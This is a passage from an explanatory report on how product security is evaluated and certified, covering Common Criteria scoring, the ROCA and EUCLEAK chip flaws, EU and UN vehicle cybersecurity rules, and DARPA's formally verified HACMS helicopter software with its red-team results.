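Other product types have their own tables. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, covers devices such as payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. To count as resistant to attackers with High potential, such a device must withstand every attack that scores less than 35 points, compared with 25 in the general table. If the supplier, laboratory and certifying body can't agree on a score, the certifying body decides. Car makers use a similar points system to rate how feasible attacks are, as part of a type approval that doesn't produce a public score.

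ENISA also scores the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another device, but the evaluator then adds the two scores. An attack with 20 points for devising and 5 for repeating gets the same total as one with 12 and 13, although the first is much worse for the owner of 200 identical drones because it is easier to repeat.

Evaluators also can't score an attack that nobody has thought of. Under the protection profiles used in the US, they search public sources for known vulnerabilities and test whether an attacker with Basic attack potential could exploit them. Patel points out that this search depends on knowing the names of the product's components, and can't reveal an old software library that the supplier forgot to list. He also argues that the search for unknown flaws depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. At AVA_VAN.4 and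 above, the evaluator has to examine all the design evidence using a method planned in advance, which makes an oversight less likely but doesn't show that no flaw remains.

The evaluators' report may leave out even known weaknesses. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certifying body FMV, states that an evaluation at AVA_VAN.2 doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate attack potential or higher. By the second evaluator's estimate, that would exclude the attack on the radio module.

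### Flaws that evaluators missed

In 2017, a group of mainly Czech researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in the way certain chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated RSA keys. An RSA key pair is built from two large secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work them out from the public key. To save time, Infineon's software constructed each prime p as k·M + (65537^a mod M), where M is a fixed product of small primes and only k and a are random. This left so few candidates that an attacker could recover the primes from the public key alone. The researchers estimated that breaking a key of a common length would take at most about 140 years on a single processor core, and the work could be split across many rented computers.

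Infineon had not published the method, so outside cryptographers could not examine it. According to the evaluated product's security target, the product generated keys by the standard algorithm, but a German laboratory approved Infineon's different method and the German certifying body, BSI, issued certificates. Certified chips with the flaw had been on the market since 2012 at the latest, so the flaw went unnoticed for at least five years. Estonia had put the vulnerable chip into more than 750,000 identity cards.

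The division of work may partly explain why certification missed ROCA. The 2022 Common Criteria manual excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from the vulnerability analysis, so the attack potential score was unlikely to expose ROCA. Evaluators separately check whether a product implements its algorithm correctly, and that check should have revealed the difference between the claimed algorithm and the one actually used.

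EUCLEAK, a 2024 paper by Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab, showed that Infineon's software for another signature method took slightly longer over one calculation for some secret numbers than for others. An attacker who opens a device containing the chip, such as a YubiKey security key, can measure its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and later calculate the secret key. High-grade evaluations of smart card chips are meant to test resistance to such measurements, but by Roche's count the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

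Those 80 evaluations were probably much weaker evidence than 80 independent attempts, because they covered related products containing the same software and the laboratories worked from the same body of known attacks.

As Patel recounts, researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by making a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. Nobody involved in the evaluation had thought of an attack that cheap, so they never scored it.

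### What the certificates prevented

These cases show that certified products can have serious flaws, but not whether they have fewer flaws than other products. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) approached that question by using computers to analyse tens of thousands of certification documents. They trained models to match certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws, and to identify which certified products refer to one another. Without this information, a buyer has trouble finding out, for example, which identity cards contain a certified chip with a newly discovered flaw.

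Janovsky and colleagues also identified security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This finding is better evidence for certification than a list of scandals is against it, because it comes from a large number of products. But it is a correlation, and products that meet a demanding requirement may also be simpler, come from more careful suppliers, or have attracted less scrutiny. A fair test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones under equally determined attack.

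Defenders of certification can point out that the flaws a laboratory finds before certification never appear in a vulnerability database. Patel describes routine cases in which the security target lists twelve sets of encryption methods but the device offers only nine, or the device accepts a deliberately broken certificate chain and so trusts a server it should reject. The evaluator stops the tests until the supplier has resolved the discrepancy. Patel also says that evaluators reliably catch easily found flaws and known vulnerabilities in components by searching public sources, provided that the components are listed honestly. He gives no figures for how often either happens, and outsiders can't count the breaches prevented because laboratories keep their clients' results confidential.

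EUCLEAK also supports the defenders' case, because the attack requires physical possession of the device, expertise and equipment costing about 11,000 euros. Roche advised users that signing in with an affected security key was still safer than signing in without one. A certificate may therefore have been wrong about the strongest attackers but still useful to someone worried about ordinary thieves. For the pharmacy chain, the risk depends largely on whether a key extracted from one drone works only for that drone or, as in the radio module example, for the whole fleet.

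### One version on one day

A certificate covers one version in one configuration, so it no longer applies once the system receives its first security update. Certifying bodies can extend a certificate to minor updates, but Patel observes that this takes longer than attackers need to exploit a flaw.

The configuration changes as well. A technician may turn on an old encryption method to connect an older device and forget to turn it off. Some settings disappear at the next restart because the manual left out the command that saves them. Patel suggests giving each device a status command that shows the administrator whether the device is still in the evaluated configuration.

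After ROCA, the French and German certifying bodies did not withdraw the affected certificates. BSI, the German body, held that it could withdraw a certificate only if it had issued the certificate on a false basis, such as wrong evidence, and that users must expect any certificate to lose validity as attacks improve. The supplier has to request and pay for a new assessment.

The repeated automatic checks that Kunz and colleagues propose belong to an approach called continuous certification. The EU-funded project MEDINA developed this approach for cloud services and based its work on a draft EU certification scheme from December 2020. The partners selected 33 requirements for the highest assurance level, most of which called for automatic monitoring. They described in vendor-neutral terms how a provider could meet each requirement, then defined metrics for the monitoring tools. According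 to MEDINA's *Continuously certifiable technical and organizational measures and Catalogue of cloud security metrics-v1* (2021), by October 2021 the catalogue contained more than 250 metrics, each with a data type, a range of values, a measurement interval and a formula.

Kunz and colleagues found that metrics in projects of this kind were hard to reuse because each project defined them differently. They split a requirement into six parts: who must act, what they must do, on which kind of resource, by what means, within what scope and for what purpose. The terms for the resource and the means must come from a shared vocabulary, which makes duplicate metrics and gaps easier to spot. Each metric has a description for people and a version in code, and an auditor can look up the exact version used to produce a result.

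One example starts from a German catalogue's requirement that cloud services use strong encryption and authentication when customers' data cross public networks. The resource is anything that offers encryption in transit, and the means is a strong protocol. The metric compares the protocol setting with a target value such as TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

On the server that sends flight orders to the drones, the check passes as long as the setting equals TLS. If an attacker steals an operator's password and orders a drone to land in his garden, the order travels over an encrypted connection and the check still passes. The metric measures the configuration, not what the drone does. It also doesn't check authentication, which was part of the original requirement.

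Kunz and colleagues allow for more ambitious metrics that summarise the results of complex tests, which could include a weekly attack by a red team. They warn that suppliers may optimise for the metrics instead of security, and they have yet to test the method in practice. Continuous configuration checks would catch the technician's forgotten setting, but the chain would still not know whether a new software version resists the attackers that the old one resisted.

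### The European scheme

The EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria. The European Commission passed the EUCC regulation in January 2024, and it has applied since 27 February 2025. EUCC replaces the national schemes for the same products, though those schemes had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already in progress. Certification is voluntary unless another law or a buyer requires it.

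EUCC has two assurance levels, based on the grade of vulnerability analysis. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. A buyer can therefore see more clearly than from an EAL which attackers the product should resist, though the level still depends on the points evaluators assign. In the radio module example, the dispute over whether the attack requires a proficient person or an expert would decide whether the supplier could obtain a "high" certificate.

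The scheme also limits how long certificates last, normally to at most five years. If a new vulnerability may affect a certified product, the certificate holder must analyse its impact and report to the certifying body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These rules address part of what went wrong after ROCA, but they take effect only once somebody has found the flaw.

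## Type approval of cars: a legal requirement without a score

Common Criteria certification is usually voluntary, but a manufacturer can't sell a new car in the EU without an approval that covers cyber-attacks. The rules are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. Under these rules, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before it is sold. This is called type approval. Regulation 155 applies to cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit, whether or not a person drives them.

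### What the authority examines

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to buy self-driving vans as well as drones. Before an authority can approve a type of van, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for dealing with the risk of attack. The manufacturer must show how its staff identify and rate risks, test vehicles, keep the risk assessment current and manage suppliers. These processes must cover development, production and the period after production until the last van of that type is off the road. The manufacturer must also deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define in days or weeks.

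The authority then examines the van itself. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment covering about thirty groups of threats listed in an annex, from dishonest staff with access to a server to a virus on a USB stick. It must then protect the van against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. The authority, or a test organisation it has appointed, checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a real vehicle, focusing on risks the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer ignored a listed threat or tested too little, the authority must refuse approval.

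Any country that applies the regulation can grant the approval, and the others recognise it. The vehicle carries a mark with a number for the approving country, such as E4 for the Netherlands. The certificate for the management system is valid for at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. If it lapses, the authority reconsiders the vehicle approvals that depended on it.

The approval can remain valid after a software update, whereas a Common Criteria certificate, strictly speaking, does not. The manufacturer must notify the authority of every change that affects the vehicle's security performance, and the authority decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or more tests are needed.

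The manufacturer must also keep watching for attacks on vans already in use and be able to detect them from vehicle data and logs. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority, including new attacks, and confirm that its security measures are still effective. The authority can order the manufacturer to correct a measure that no longer works. The regulation doesn't require anyone to send the report to the vans' owners.

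Each authority decides for itself what counts as good enough. Before it grants its first approval, it must upload its methods and "minimum performance levels" to a secure database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment. The Italian Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), for example, sets out separate procedures for the manufacturer's certificate and the vehicle. If authorities can't agree on a method, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation.

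### Where it applies, and what is changing

In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. *UNECE R155*, by the software company itemis, explains that a new type cannot be approved, and so cannot enter the market, without evidence of a management system. Japan also applies the regulation. The US does not belong to the agreement behind it and lets manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. China has its own mandatory standard, which took effect in January 2026.

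An amendment that entered into force in January 2025 extended Regulation 155 to motorcycles and similar light vehicles, with easier conditions for types approved before July 2029. Governments discussed further changes in 2026 but had not adopted any by September. The regulation was not on the Council of the EU's list of rules that the UN forum might amend in June, and a GlobalAutoRegs report shows that a working group was still reviewing proposals in September.

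One dispute is over whether manufacturers may get the certificate from one country and the vehicle approval from another. Germany reported that one such case had made assessment and enforcement harder, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online index of vehicle rules. Germany proposed that the same authority should issue both. In April the UK warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that work with several authorities, but in May it joined Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in proposing the change.

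Another UK proposal matters more for self-driving vehicles. It would have manufacturers identify risks from the companies that operate fleets and tell those companies what minimum security their workstations need. Regulation 155 makes manufacturers manage risks from their suppliers, but a fleet operator is a customer, so this doesn't cover it. If attackers break into the pharmacy chain's control room, for example, they might send the vans instructions that look genuine.

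Germany has also asked which authority is responsible once production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer goes out of business. In that case, there may be nobody left to monitor its vans for attacks, and the duty to do so would do little to protect their owners.

### A forged order to brake

Regulation 155 doesn't prescribe a method for rating risks. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard from the International Organization for Standardization and SAE International, an engineers' association.

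Consider a van whose computers exchange messages over a CAN bus, a shared internal network. In its basic form, a CAN message carries no proof of who sent it. When the computer that watches for obstacles sends a brake request, the brake controller obeys. An attacker who can send a forged request could therefore stop the van. Under ISO/SAE 21434, an analyst would assess this threat as follows:

1. **Asset.** The asset is the brake request, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody can forge or alter it.
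2. **Damage scenario.** The van brakes hard on a motorway although the road is clear, and a lorry runs into it.
3. **Impact rating.** The analyst rates the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe. People could die, so the safety impact is severe.
4. **Attack path.** The attacker uses a flaw in the entertainment system, which is connected to the mobile network. From there she gets past the gateway that separates it from the driving functions and sends forged brake requests.
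5. **Feasibility rating.** The analyst can award points for the difficulty of the attack, much as Common Criteria evaluators do. The total gives a rating of high, medium, low or very low.
6. **Risk value.** The analyst combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5, where 5 is the highest risk.
7. **Treatment.** The manufacturer can avoid the risk by removing the function, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

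The manufacturer would probably reduce this risk. It could have the obstacle computer add to each request a code calculated from the message, a counter and a secret key. The brake controller would repeat the calculation and ignore any request with the wrong code. This would stop an attacker who controls only the entertainment system, but not one who takes over the obstacle computer, which holds the key. The analyst would have to rate that attack path too.

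Most of these steps involve judgement. The analyst has to think of the attack path before she can rate it, and the manufacturer decides how to combine the ratings and which risks to accept. Only adding up the points and looking up the result are mechanical.

A small difference in one estimate can change the result substantially. Suppose two analysts agree that the attack needs an expert (6 points) with restricted information about the van (3 points), but no special equipment or opportunity (0 points each). One estimates that it would take four weeks, the other six. In the standard's example table, a time of up to a month scores 4 points, and a longer time of up to six months scores 17. The first analyst's total is therefore 13, which means high feasibility, and the second's is 26, which means very low. With the standard's example risk matrix, the same threat then has a risk value of 5 for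 the first analyst and 2 for the second.

Manufacturers don't have to use these tables, and a finer scale for time would narrow the gap. But the rating also affects the official test, because the authority concentrates on risks the manufacturer rated high. If the second analyst works for the manufacturer, the authority may never try to forge a brake request. Under the regulation's annex, a vehicle "shall verify" the messages it receives from outside, but the manufacturer only "should" consider measures to detect malicious messages inside the vehicle, such as a forged brake request.

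There is some evidence on how consistently people make such judgements, but it comes from software in general. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 users of CVSS, a widely used system for scoring the severity of software flaws. ISO/SAE 21434 allows analysts to base the feasibility rating on part of CVSS. The users disagreed about several common kinds of flaw, and when 59 of them rated the same flaws again later, 68% gave a different severity rating. Most of them therefore did not meet the condition in NIST's review that a team should reach the same result when it repeats an assessment. Car makers' analysts usually work in teams with detailed internal guidance, so they may be more consistent.

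### Assurance levels for car parts

An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 describes four cybersecurity assurance levels, CAL1 to CAL4, which indicate how thoroughly a manufacturer should develop and test a part. In the standard's example, the level depends on the possible impact and on how close an attacker must get. A forged brake request has a severe impact, so the brake system needs CAL4 if an attacker can send the request through the mobile network, but only CAL2 if the attacker has to open the vehicle and connect a device to the wiring.

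The level is useful in a contract because the manufacturer can tell a supplier that the brake controller needs CAL4, and both know that this means more rigorous and more independent tests. But like a Common Criteria EAL, the level doesn't measure how hard the finished controller is to attack. The annex is only informative, so a manufacturer can follow the standard without using the levels.

ISO and SAE started work on another document, ISO/SAE 8475, to define the levels further. It was still in development in 2024. The project also covers "targeted attack feasibility", which states how difficult attacks on the finished product should be. That would be closer to what a buyer wants to know, but someone would still have to judge whether the product meets the target.

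### What the buyer learns from an approval

The pharmacy chain can't use the approval to rank two approved vans, because the risk assessments and test results stay with the manufacturers and the authorities. Even if the chain could read them, it couldn't reliably compare a risk value of 2 for one van with a value of 3 for the other, because the manufacturers may have used different tables and considered different attack paths.

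The approval also gives little information about attacks through what the van's cameras see. The annex lists false satellite signals, interference with sensors, and a magnet that misleads a gearbox sensor, but not altered traffic signs or patterns that confuse image recognition. The listed measure against interference with sensors is to secure systems with remote access, which doesn't help against a sticker on a road sign. But another entry suggests that comparing data from several sources could expose manipulated sensor data.

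Manufacturers must consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could still ask about altered signs. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign threatens no component, since the camera correctly records what is there.

Researchers have found serious flaws in cars from manufacturers subject to the regulation. In July 2025, the security company PCA Cyber Security disclosed PerfektBlue, four flaws in Bluetooth software that several car makers had bought from a supplier. The researchers used them to take over entertainment systems from Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Skoda. Volkswagen replied that an attacker had to be within five to seven metres of a car with its ignition on and the system ready to pair, and that the user had to accept the connection. The researchers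 did not show a way to reach the brakes from the entertainment system. The supplier had provided a fix in September 2024, but ten months later some car makers had still not passed it on to drivers. The regulation requires a fix within a "reasonable timeframe", so the owner of such a car has no date by which to expect it.

In December 2024, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, reported that data from about 800,000 of the Volkswagen group's electric cars had been accessible on the internet. The data showed where many of the cars had been. The cause was a misconfigured cloud system. The regulation's annex already listed the unintended sharing of data through administrators' errors as a threat.

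As with the flaws in certified chips, these cases don't show whether approval reduces breaches. Some of the cars may also date from before the regulation applied to their manufacturers.

### Why approve a process

Regulators have reasons to examine a manufacturer's processes rather than rely on a fixed set of tests. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023) traces the use of process audits to the spread of electronics in cars. Authorities could test brakes and tyres fully, but anti-lock brakes and more complex systems involved too many situations to test, so authorities began to audit how manufacturers worked. Self-driving systems involve even more situations.

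Security adds a further reason, because manufacturers and attackers can both prepare for a test if they know exactly what it is. A score would also go out of date, while the duty to monitor and repair continues. One well-run security team can protect all of a manufacturer's models.

New UN rules on automated driving take the same approach. The co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's management system, a safety case (an assurance case for the vehicle's safety) and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. The International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers expressed the industry's satisfaction and said that the result bridged different certification regimes, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global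 Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules don't prescribe a single performance metric.

These are good arguments against replacing the audit with a score, but weaker arguments against publishing figures. Authorities already receive yearly reports on attacks and countermeasures, and could publish, for example, how many days each manufacturer took to repair a serious flaw after learning of it. Manufacturers might respond by reporting fewer flaws or rating them as less serious, so an authority would have to check the figures. Still, the pharmacy chain would learn more from checked repair times than from two identical approval marks.

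### A French proposal for the whole transport system

The French research project PRISSMA, which ran from April 2021 to April 2024, proposed a more detailed evaluation for automated road transport. *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, by Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, takes many of the evaluation's concepts from the Common Criteria. Evaluators identify the threats, set security requirements to counter them, and then choose checks to test whether the system meets those requirements. The amount of checking depends on the risk.

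The proposal covers the vehicle, roadside equipment, the developers' premises, and the control centres from which people can direct vehicles remotely. An evaluation under PRISSMA would therefore examine the pharmacy chain's control room, the source of the risk that the UK later raised under Regulation 155. The proposal also sets separate requirements for AI components, such as those that identify objects around the vehicle.

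Bannour and colleagues want the security requirements to be as fixed as possible. If every manufacturer can meet an objective in its own way, evaluators have to design a new examination for each product, and their results are hard to compare. Regulation 155 gives manufacturers more freedom, since they can use another measure if a listed one is unsuitable or insufficient. PRISSMA's approach would make results easier to compare, but a fixed list of requirements can hold back better solutions and needs regular revision, which the proposal provides for.

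For large computer systems, PRISSMA recommends audits rather than extensive technical tests. A control centre may contain hundreds of computers, and staff may change parts of it every day, so testers can't examine every connection in a reasonable time, but a vehicle's radio unit is small enough to evaluate in detail. PRISSMA therefore combines both methods, and the result for the whole system depends partly on the evaluations of its critical components.

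The proposed scheme also includes rules for the format and validity period of results, responsibilities, certification, and maintaining assurance after changes. It is intended to fit into existing type approval rather than replace it. It is still a proposal and does not have the legal force of Regulation 155.

### Checks after the vehicle is on the road

Kusnirakova and Buhnova argue that certification must account for changes while a vehicle is in use. They reviewed standards for automated driving published or confirmed between 2016 and 2022 and found that only seven dealt with updates to a certified system without full recertification. These standards typically called for documentation of the change, thorough tests, and monitoring on the road. The others did not make clear whether a certificate would still be valid after an update that enabled the car to recognise a new traffic sign.

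Regulation 155's rules on changes and continual monitoring partly address this criticism. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers how manufacturers manage software updates. But the authority relies on the manufacturer to report changes, and the yearly report can arrive long after an attack. Kusnirakova and Buhnova want quality control to continue at runtime, though their criticism covers safety and ethics as well as security.

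The EU-funded project CERTAIN is developing a system to assess automated vehicles throughout their lives with data from real operation, and it consulted manufacturers and approval authorities on what the system should do. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that periodic inspections were not designed for such complex technology. In April 2026, the article described this kind of assessment in general as "conceptual, not yet operational". CERTAIN focuses mainly on safety, so its data may not reveal an attacker who doesn't change how the van drives.

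The new UN rules make monitoring after deployment a legal duty. The UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they include continuous monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Because countries have different approval systems, there are two texts. Draft regulation number 185 is for countries with type approval, and a global technical regulation also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the reporting framework as a way to promote safety over the life of the vehicle.

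Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The UN will consider it adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

Since 2022, an EU regulation on fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) has required manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime, and to have a safety management system. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking an authority could approve, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). A larger fleet gives a manufacturer more data, but one flaw can then affect more vehicles.

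Safety reports and security reports can describe the same event differently. If an attacker forges a brake request and the pharmacy chain's van stops on an empty motorway, a safety report could count the stop as a false detection by the obstacle detector, and engineers might spend weeks adjusting a detector that works. To recognise the attack, they need logs that show which computer sent the request. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep data for such investigations, but an attacker who can forge brake requests may also try to alter the logs, which the regulation's annex also lists as a threat.

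## A helicopter with mathematically verified software

The US military research agency DARPA tried to replace estimates of security with proof in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a red team then attacked it. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines high-assurance systems as functionally correct, with appropriate safety and security properties. The aircraft project ran from 2012 to 2017 and used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots.

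### What a proof adds to a test

Formal verification has three parts. A specification states mathematically what a program must do. A model describes the program and what it depends on, such as the effect of each instruction. A proof, with every step checked by computer, shows that all possible runs of the model satisfy the specification.

Suppose a drone must never fly faster than 20 metres per second. A function in its software receives the requested speed as a 64-bit whole number and returns the smaller of that number and 20. An engineer testing a billion inputs per second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A proof needs only two cases. If the request is 20 or less, so is the result, and if the request is higher, the result is 20.

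The function also accepts a request for −500, which is a command for the drone to fly backwards at 500 metres per second. The proof is correct, but the engineer forgot to put a lower limit in the specification.

For real programs, people write the argument in a proof assistant, software that rejects any step that doesn't follow. Two laboratories that run the same checker on the same proof will get the same result, while Common Criteria evaluators can't guarantee that they will award the same points. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) presents proof assistants as a general answer to the worry that complex security tools contain errors. But a passed check shows only that one model has one property, so a buyer can't use it to rank two drones unless both suppliers have proved the same thing.

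There is some evidence that verified code has fewer errors. In 2011, the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. He had found them by feeding the compilers random programs. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the HACMS programme, point out in *The HACMS program* that even CompCert, a verified compiler, had bugs in a part that nobody had verified and in the model of the hardware. Regehr's group found bugs in the middle section of every other compiler, but six years of processor time turned up none of these in CompCert. Common Criteria certificates lack this kind of comparison, although random programs are a weaker test than a determined attacker.

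### Keeping the camera away from the flight controls

Each aircraft had a flight computer, which read the sensors and moved the controls, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and handled the camera. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the whole design and had the source code but couldn't touch the aircraft. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and they didn't consider radio jamming.

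The helicopter's mission software had 87,000 lines of code, far too many to verify in full, so the team placed a small verified program, the seL4 kernel, underneath it. The kernel is the only part of the operating system with full control of the computer. It keeps programs in separate areas of memory. One program can affect another only if it holds a capability, which is a reference to a particular object combined with a set of rights over it.

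Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion. They first ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This step alone added no security. Then they divided the software into separate parts with limited communication between them. They rewrote the critical parts in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and left the camera software in a virtual machine running Linux, an ordinary operating system.

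The aim was that an attacker who had taken over the camera software still couldn't alter the flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the developers of seL4, explains the argument for the quadcopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* builds it up in these steps:

1. In the design, the camera's virtual machine has no direct connection to the flight computer. It can only pass messages to a trusted component, which holds the cryptographic keys and forwards authenticated commands from the ground.
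2. A tool turns the design into a detailed list of access rights. It also generates a proof that these rights connect only the components that the design connects.
3. A theorem about seL4 states that no component can ever gain more authority than the access policy allows.
4. A second theorem states that no component can change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine therefore can't overwrite the keys or send her own commands to the flight computer.
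5. For one family of ARM processors, another proof extends these results from seL4's source code to the machine code that actually runs.

The developers acknowledge gaps in this chain. The proof for the program that sets up the access rights covers a precise model of the program but not its code, though the developers remark that this is still more formal proof than the Common Criteria require even at EAL7. Ivory protects the trusted component from memory errors but doesn't guarantee that the component forwards the right commands. The last step, from the theorems to the security of the whole aircraft, is an informal argument.

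The developers list the full set of proofs as current for ARM processors, but the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor, so the complete proof apparently didn't apply to it. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, considered using VxWorks acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

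The helicopter's camera also legitimately influences the flight. In one navigation mode, the helicopter circles the point the camera is aimed at, so false camera data can send it somewhere else without breaking any access rule. The team therefore added a geofence, a component that checks the helicopter's position and speed and makes it circle on the spot before it leaves a permitted area. The realistic claim is that a compromised camera can't take the helicopter out of that area.

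### Six weeks with the source code

The red team were professional testers who had the source code and design documents throughout. The table combines the accounts by Fisher and colleagues and by Cofer and colleagues.

| Stage | Starting position | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Unrestricted access | Six weeks | Took control of the quadcopter in flight; compromised the helicopter within an hour |
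| Phase 1, quadcopter | Radio contact only | Six weeks | No breach |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | Radio contact, then administrator rights in the camera's Linux system | Six weeks | Destroyed the camera application but could not get out of its virtual machine or disturb the flight |
| Phase 3, both aircraft | Remote attacks and attacks from less critical components on board | Not stated | No exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts |

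The second phase was especially informative because the testers had administrator rights. Without those rights, they might have spent six weeks failing to get into Linux, and nobody would have learned whether an attacker who controlled Linux could reach the rest of the system. Fisher and colleagues report that in one test the red team attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying, and only the camera application failed.

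The best-known flight, in February 2017, was a demonstration with prepared attacks and a safety pilot on board who did not touch the controls. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes a USB device, built by the red team, that imitated a keyboard and repeatedly commanded the camera to fold away. This worked on the original software, but on the new version the virus could not leave the data recorder's virtual machine. Boeing wrote the second attack itself, altering the camera software to report a point on a mountain outside the geofence, but the geofence stopped the helicopter from going there.

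Six weeks without a breach is modest evidence on its own. The published accounts don't give the size of the red team, but five full-time members would have spent 30 person-weeks. By the earlier arithmetic, that supports a mean effort to breach of only about 10 person-weeks. The comparison with the original vehicles is much stronger evidence, because an attack that had taken less than an hour no longer worked after weeks of trying, and the proofs offer an explanation for the difference.

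But a buyer can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, and the new one rejected any command it couldn't authenticate. The team had also divided up the software and replaced much of it with code in a safer language. A third aircraft with all these changes but an unverified kernel might have survived the same six weeks, but HACMS had no such aircraft.

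In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team found the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". The team said it had found no failures of isolation, but this covers only the formally verified components it assessed.

### What lies outside the proof

The seL4 developers state that their confidentiality proof excludes timing, the gap that Spectre exposed, and several of them had published measurements of timing leaks on seL4 in 2014. The theorem that Böhme counts as violated therefore still holds, strictly speaking. But a buyer who had read only that seL4's confidentiality was proven would have been wrong about how secure the drone's computer was.

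Rowhammer is more dangerous for the flight controls. In this attack, a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that the contents of neighbouring cells change. Code in the camera's virtual machine might this way alter memory that seL4 would never let it write to. Rockwell Collins explicitly states that verification does not protect against attacks of this kind.

A forged GPS signal can reach the flight computer without breaking any isolation, because it arrives through a sensor that the computer is supposed to read. Access rights determine who may deliver data, but they don't guarantee that the data are true. The geofence wouldn't necessarily help, since the aircraft compares the boundary with its own estimate of its position. Theft of an operator's identity causes a similar problem. The team assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, and Cofer and colleagues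 see no straightforward defence against somebody who impersonates that user.

Specifications can also omit something an attacker can do. According to Böhme, Bognar and colleagues examined Sancus and VRASED, two designs for protected areas in small processors that came with security proofs. They found seven attacker capabilities missing from the formal models and nine assumptions they could exploit. Such omissions are hard to catch by reading the specification more carefully. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

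Parts added later are less of a problem if they stay inside an existing virtual machine, because the argument already assumes that an attacker controls everything in there. A new connection is a bigger problem. Suppose the pharmacy chain buys a module that chooses landing sites from camera images and connects it to the flight plan. seL4 would enforce the new access policy as reliably as the old one, but the new policy lets the camera influence where the drone lands. Engineers would have to repeat the argument about the whole system, although the HACMS tools can redo parts of it automatically from the revised design.

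Fisher and colleagues stress that results apply only if the assumptions hold, and that a guarantee "may be weaker than needed". The seL4 developers add that verification makes assumptions about hardware and configuration explicit, so engineers know what they still have to test. These explicit assumptions would help the pharmacy chain more than a certificate that just names a level, because the chain could ask the supplier which processor the proof covers, or have a laboratory try Rowhammer on the drone's memory chips.

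The reply is weaker when nobody realised they were making an assumption, as with some of the assumptions behind Sancus and VRASED. Böhme adds that even a written assumption can be hard to check on a real system. Still, when a proof-based claim fails, there is usually a specific assumption to repair, whereas the buyer of a breached product with a good score may have no idea why the score was wrong.

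### The cost, and who writes the proofs

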